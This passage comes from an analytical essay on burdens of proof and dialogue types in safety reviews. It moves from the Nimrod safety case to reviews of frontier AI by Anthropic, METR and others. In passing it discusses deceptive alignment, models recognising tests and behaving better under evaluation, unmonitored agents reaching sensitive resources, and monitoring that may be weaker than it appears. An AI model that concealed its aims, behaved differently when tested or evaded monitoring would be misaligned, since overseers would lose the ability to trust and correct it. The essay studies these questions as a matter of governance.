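The change in the Nimrod case was slower and harder to see. Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage the crew could not reach. His official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed the safety case for missing the danger.

Haddon-Cave, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, explains that a safety case exists to find potentially catastrophic hazards, rate them and reduce the danger before an accident happens. That requires inquiry. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the safety case became an exercise in documentation instead of analysis.

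In the vocabulary of dialogue types, which Haddon-Cave does not use, an inquiry had turned into the defence of a conclusion. It was an odd sort of persuasion, because on Walton's definition nobody can persuade people of something they already accept. The shift did not serve the inquiry, and the participants never went back to looking for hazards. They could hardly have announced the change, since most of them did not think there was anything left to find out.

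According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Among them was H73, the fuel leak hazard, which eventually received the "Improbable" rating that Yuan and Kelly criticize. People who believe that the aircraft is safe anyway see an open hazard as just unfinished paperwork. In an inquiry, it is an unanswered question, and in a persuasion dialogue it is a missing premise, because the argument from hazard avoidance requires the developer to have addressed every identified hazard.

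"Safe anyway" is also an argument from ignorance. Thirty years without a catastrophic fire is some evidence of safety, but it would be much stronger if the aircraft had stayed the same and somebody had been looking carefully for leaks. Under this assumption, anyone worried about leaks had to show that the aircraft was dangerous, when the safety case should have shown that it was safe.

Other explanations account for much of what happened. In a speech at the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference, Haddon-Cave listed heavy use of an ageing aircraft, funding cuts, the outsourcing of the safety case, and earlier fuel leaks that people had come to regard as normal. Chapter 13 of his report describes how reorganization and savings targets made safety a lower priority at the Ministry of Defence while the Nimrod needed more care.

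These pressures do not fully explain the safety case, which took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the report as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The belief that there was nothing to find helps to explain why all that work found so little. But Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, and a competent advocate for the aircraft would have noticed that many hazards were still open. Analysing the types of dialogue therefore adds less here than it does for Challenger.

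### Announcing and recording a change

Both accidents suggest some simple precautions, though there is little evidence about how well they would work. At the start of a review, the chair should write down the question, the type of dialogue, who has to prove what and to what standard, and what happens if they fail. One sentence would have been enough for the Challenger teleconference: "The shuttle does not launch unless someone shows that the joint will seal at the forecast temperature."

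If a review changes from one kind to another, the chair should record who asked for the change, why, and whether the participants intend to change back. The chair should not treat silence as agreement. Nobody answered Reinartz's question to everyone on the call, but Boisjoly had just lost an argument with his own managers and testified that nobody polled him. A chair who asked each engineer by name would probably have got a different response.

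The participants then need to restate the burdens and decide which earlier concessions still apply. The table shows what they might write if the insulin pump failed its licensing review and the regulator agreed to consider supervised use in hospitals.

| | Licensing review | Decision about supervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Type of dialogue | Persuasion | Deliberation |
| Question | Is the rate of dangerous doses below 0.004 per hour? | Should some patients use the pump while testing continues? |
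| Burden | The manufacturer must prove that it is. | Anyone who recommends an option must show that it is feasible and better than the others. |
| If nobody meets the burden | The pump gets no licence. | The group compares the options again, including the existing treatment. |
| Earlier concessions | The reviewer accepted the evidence on every hazard except dosing. | This stands only where the evidence applies to hospital wards. |
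| Status of the safety claim | Not proved | Still not proved, whatever the group decides |

The last row prevents a later reader from citing the decision as proof that the pump met the limit.

Participants should also be able to stop the discussion and ask what they are deciding and who has the burden of proof. Lund testified that he should have noticed the reversal but did not. People find it hard to notice such changes while they are arguing, so it makes sense to have someone who is not arguing for either side watch for them.

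Announcing a shift does not make it acceptable. Marshall's managers could have openly declared that Thiokol had to prove the launch unsafe, and the launch would have been just as dangerous. A party that would benefit from a lighter burden of proof should not be able to change it during the review. Whoever set the burden should decide whether to change it, and should do so when no launch depends on the decision.

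Record-keeping can also become a formality. The Military Aviation Authority's safety case manual now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. Knowing the pitfalls is useful, but the Nimrod hazards were already marked as open, and the aircraft kept flying. Somebody who can stop the project has to read the record. Nobody had told Gene Thomas, Challenger's launch director, about Thiokol's objection, and he testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

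## What kind of dialogue reviews of frontier AI are

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have no settled format for telling reviewers how dangerous their systems are. Some researchers want them to write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, would prefer that they publish what he calls risk reports.

### Risk reports or safety cases

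Greenblatt wants a risk report to compile the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company's AI poses now and in the near future. It would cover incidents in which models misbehaved, security failures, interviews with employees, whether the company kept its own safety commitments, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The writers would have to decide which evidence matters, but they would not have to judge the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial stake would then review the report, ask for more information, and say publicly whether the company had redacted anything important.

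He objects to safety cases mainly because of their effect on the people who write them. He argues that writing one puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". This is the old worry about confirmation bias, but he thinks it is worse at AI companies, because a company that failed to make a good safety case very probably wouldn't stop, and its researchers would be justifying something it was going to do anyway. He adds that experts disagree a great deal about the risks, so evidence is more useful to them than one side's argument.

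Greenblatt does not use the vocabulary of dialogue types. In that vocabulary, he wants an inquiry and expects safety cases to produce persuasion.

He also sets out a counterargument. Developers should have the burden of proof, and a company that only has to collect evidence no longer needs a good reason to think its system is safe. The evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. If an inquiry ends in "not settled", people could say either that the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, or that nobody has compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to carry on.

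Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers. But he predicts that if everyone insisted on safety cases, companies would write bad ones, and pointing out the flaws would not be enough to make anyone take strong action. He also predicts that employees would be less likely to look for evidence of risk. He would still like developers to say when they can no longer argue compellingly for a high degree of safety. They might even include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticize, as long as it was not the main part.

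His prediction is plausible for a company that reviews itself, since the only penalty for a bad argument is embarrassment. It is much less convincing where a regulator can withhold permission, because a company whose safety case fails would have to stop. The two sides are partly talking about different institutions. A regulator could demand everything Greenblatt wants in a risk report and also require the developer to prove that the risk is acceptable.

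A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made the simpler objection that calling the document a risk report would do little to make its writers discuss extreme dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since provided a test of this.

### A risk report that argues for safety

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment, which means roughly that a model has aims its developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims:

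1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably stop known or context-dependent misalignment from causing a catastrophe.
6. They are somewhat likely to do the same for unknown pervasive misalignment.
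7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

All eight are reassuring, and together they support an overall assessment of the risk. That is effectively a safety case under a different name, so the commenter seems to have been right about the effect of a new title.

But an advocate would have left some of the report out, since a party to a persuasion dialogue has no duty to volunteer facts that weaken its case. Anthropic lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic's awkward disclosures include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive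 resources.

The report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Those benefits may matter to someone deliberating over whether the company should continue, but they have no bearing on any of the eight claims, so they are no reason to be less worried about misalignment.

Claude's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, which Anthropic also includes, is harder to classify. If Claude were misaligned, its opinion would be worth little, so citing its approval as evidence for the third claim would be circular. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them without trusting Claude.

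### Risk cases and the analogy with other industries

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reviewers of frontier AI look at "risk cases" alongside safety cases. A risk case is an argument that the system is dangerous, much like the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. The International AI Safety Report has since cited the recommendation.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that the method's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

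The second point weakens the first. The ministry may have had good reasons for not replacing safety cases, but those reasons count against Clymer and colleagues' proposal only if they are also reasons not to have both documents. Still, the history shows that anyone proposing risk cases should find out why they failed to catch on.

A more practical difficulty is that adding a risk case can shift the burden of proof. Suppose a board receives a safety case and a risk case for the same model. If the board presumes that the model is unsafe, the critics only have to raise a serious doubt. If the board picks whichever case is better argued, the critics have to match the developer's argument, probably with fewer staff and less access to the model. Adding a risk case could then make approval easier. The board should therefore say at the start that the developer still has to prove its claim even if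 the risk case is weak.

Clymer and colleagues, like Buhl and colleagues, justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that this justification works only if AI developers also adopt the methods that safety engineers use there. Those engineers begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas most proposals for AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests.

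They therefore read Greenblatt's criticism as aimed at badly done safety cases. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he asks for. They sketch such a case for two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well to conceal other aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This answers part of Greenblatt's objection, since developers have less reason to avoid bad news while changing course is still easy. But the Nimrod safety case went wrong even though British defence policy already called for challenge throughout a system's life. Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do under commercial pressure, and describing good practice doesn't show that they will follow it.

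The analogy may also fail for a reason that better methods cannot fix. Engineers choose the parts of an engine, while AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it will do. A model, unlike an insulin pump, might also behave better because somebody is testing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" the safety of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

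If Cotra is right, a persuasion dialogue about loss of control has trouble getting past its opening stage, because the parties cannot specify what evidence would be enough. This favours inquiry for now, but it is not a reason to release the model in the meantime, because a developer that cannot specify that evidence has not shown that its system is safe.

### METR reviews Anthropic's argument

In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

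The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

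Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums this up in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". METR can consistently hold both views because whether the risk is low is a separate question from whether Anthropic's argument shows that it is.

An invented example with numbers may help. Suppose Anthropic's methods would give a reassuring result 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. On the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, whose maximum is 1, a reassuring result then scores only (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.23. A reviewer who already thought it 80% likely that the risk was low, perhaps because the models were not very capable, should become only slightly more confident:

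(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 0.86.

This reviewer's best guess is that the risk is low, and most of their confidence comes from what they thought before reading the report. They give a 14% chance that the risk is high, which is far from ruling it out.

In an inquiry, this is an ordinary result. The participants report what the evidence supports and how strongly, and they may find a better reason for a conclusion than the one they started with. METR's review largely fits this description. METR had no power to decide what Anthropic did with its models, so the two were not deliberating. Anthropic arrived with a conclusion to defend, which suggests persuasion. But an opponent in a persuasion dialogue can stop after finding that the argument fails, while Jurkovic and colleagues went on to say what they believed and gave their own reason for it.

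If the review is treated as a persuasion dialogue, METR came to accept Anthropic's conclusion without being rationally persuaded, because Walton's definition of rational persuasion would have required METR to accept every premise. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval, it would have passed under a standard of proof that only required showing that low risk was more likely than not, but failed under one that required ruling out a high risk with confidence. After a review like this, a company can truthfully announce that independent reviewers agreed with its conclusion, while a critic can just as truthfully say that they found its argument inadequate.

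The reason METR agreed also limits how long its agreement holds. Good safeguards might still work on a somewhat stronger model, but the claim that a model is not capable enough to do much harm stops being true as models improve. Anyone who cites the October review in support of a later model needs to check that model's capabilities first.

### More access, and what the public can see

METR's next reviews had different terms. Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research enough to cause a catastrophe. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

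A threshold of this kind is useful to reviewers because it gives them a second, more precise claim to test. The level of risk may be a matter of judgement, but a company that has named its threshold in advance can be wrong about whether it has crossed it. Here the evidence apparently left both possibilities open, so the burden of proof matters. A "plausible" crossing is enough to trigger the extra precautions if the company must show that it has not crossed the threshold, but not if somebody else must show that it has.

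Greater access let reviewers see evidence that they could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the reviewers could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is close to what Greenblatt wanted reviewers to do about redactions.

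The review involved two dialogues. METR and Anthropic conducted something like an inquiry, in which both could see much of the evidence. METR then had to convince the public, who could not see many of the premises. Readers can ask the usual questions about expert opinion, such as whether METR is competent and independent, but they cannot check the argument, so they have to take the quality of the inquiry largely on trust. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

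Reviewers also influence the documents they review. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version from 3 March, and published both reviews. METR (2026) did the same for an earlier report on automated research, and thought the first version did not adequately support its conclusion. Participants in an inquiry should revise weak arguments, but a reviewer who has suggested improvements is partly assessing their own work the second time. Publishing both reviews at least lets readers see what changed, though it would be better still to have a fresh reviewer assess the final version.

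These arrangements were voluntary at first. In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A company that lets reviewers in by choice can also decide not to invite them back, so the two sides have to negotiate the terms of access.

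METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four companies, is unusually frank about how this affected the work. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer disclosure standards in future.

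Negotiating over access can serve an inquiry, and leaving out irrelevant criticism does not harm the findings. Letting companies withdraw silently is more worrying, because those with the worst evidence have the most reason to do so. If one did, readers would see only the companies that stayed, and the industry would look safer than it was.

### When a rival's release changes the rules

METR can say that an argument is inadequate, but the company decides what to do about it. The company's safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, is supposed to govern that decision. Some frameworks make their requirements depend on what other companies do.

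In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

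This brings deliberation into what would otherwise be a test of safety. "Our model is acceptably safe" is a claim about the model, but a developer who says "our model adds little to the danger that already exists" is comparing the world with and without the release, much as the pump's manufacturer compares the pump with the existing treatment. The second claim can be true of a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one is already available.

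Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to existing risk, is a legitimate consideration for someone deciding what to do. Withholding a model may achieve very little if anyone can download an equivalent. But judging releases by marginal risk has a serious flaw when several companies do it in turn. Suppose that each of ten companies accepts a release if it raises the total risk by no more than 10%. All ten releases can pass while the total grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level, and no company has to show that this total is acceptable.

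OpenAI's conditions help with some of this. Confirming what the rival has done adds a small inquiry to the decision, and a public announcement prevents the kind of hidden shift that makes a change of dialogue illicit. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival guarantees little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. The company also makes the comparison itself, although most of the people at risk have no part in its deliberations. A limit on total risk, set by somebody outside the industry, would deal with both problems.

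Anthropic has made a more basic change to its framework. Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the revision as necessary for flexibility.

A burden of proof matters only if failing to meet it has consequences. A company that had committed to stop would have to halt its work if its safety argument failed. Without that commitment, it can publish a weak argument, receive a critical review and continue, though the review may still be a valuable inquiry. This supports Greenblatt's prediction that a company would not stop merely because it could not make a good safety case. It also supports his critics, who would say that a company should not be free to decide for itself whether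 to stop.

### Amodei's proposal for outside control

Amodei has proposed taking some of that freedom away. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments, which developers would have to carry out
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- evaluators embedded inside the companies
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one
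- control over the pace of frontier development, with government power to block risky training

A review that could block training would have to happen earlier. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases deal mostly with deployment, and a model can do harm inside the company before anyone deploys it to the public. But a review before training has less evidence, because the model does not exist yet. The developer would have to argue from its earlier models, its safeguards and its plans for stopping if something went wrong.

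When officials have the power to block a model's release, the burden of proof may fall on either them or the developer. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials stop or discourage companies from releasing models that carry a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". On one reading, officials would have to prove that a model posed such a risk before they could act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same proposal as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. If a model has to pass a test before release, the burden is on the developer. The institute contrasts this with OpenAI's plan for an outside evaluator that could not block deployment.

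The table compares some forms that outside control could take.

| Form of control | Who must show what | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator gives advice | Nobody has to show anything before the work can continue | The company decides |
| The government can block work it proves to be dangerous | The government must show that the risk is too high | The work continues |
| The developer needs approval first | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | The work does not start |
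| The developer must wait for a fixed period | Nobody has to show anything | The work resumes when the period ends |

Only the third restores the burden of proof that Greenblatt's critics want to keep. The second reverses it, as happened in the Challenger teleconference. If officials had to prove danger to a 95% standard, they could not stop a training run they thought was 90% likely to be dangerous.

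Such a standard is plausible. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to create "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. The November outline is a separate document, but anyone turning it into law will face the same choice.

There is a reasonable argument for putting some burden of proof on the government. Anthropic warns against overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power, and officials who could stop any project without giving reasons might do so for political ends. A law could guard against this by requiring officials to explain which part of the developer's argument failed. They would then have a local burden to support their objection, while the developer would keep the global burden to show that the risk is acceptable.

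The waiting period is useful in a different way, because it gives embedded evaluators time to conduct an inquiry before the company relies on the new model, without requiring proof from anyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic is already running a 14-day version itself. How much good a longer wait would do depends on whether the evaluators could extend it if they found something alarming on the last day. Without that power, they couldn't stop the work from resuming.

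Amodei still opposes a general pause. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first two are reasons for choosing a course of action. Congress should weigh them when it deliberates over the law, but they would be out of place in a hearing on whether a particular model was safe enough to train. The third is a factual claim, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe the claim was false. Under a law that required prior approval, Anthropic would have to convince someone outside the company that it could build the technology safely.

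That law is some way off. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. They may have a better chance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But even if Congress acted quickly, the institutions would take time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's less demanding plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to create much of it. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would need even more, beginning with a standard of proof that reviewers know how to apply.
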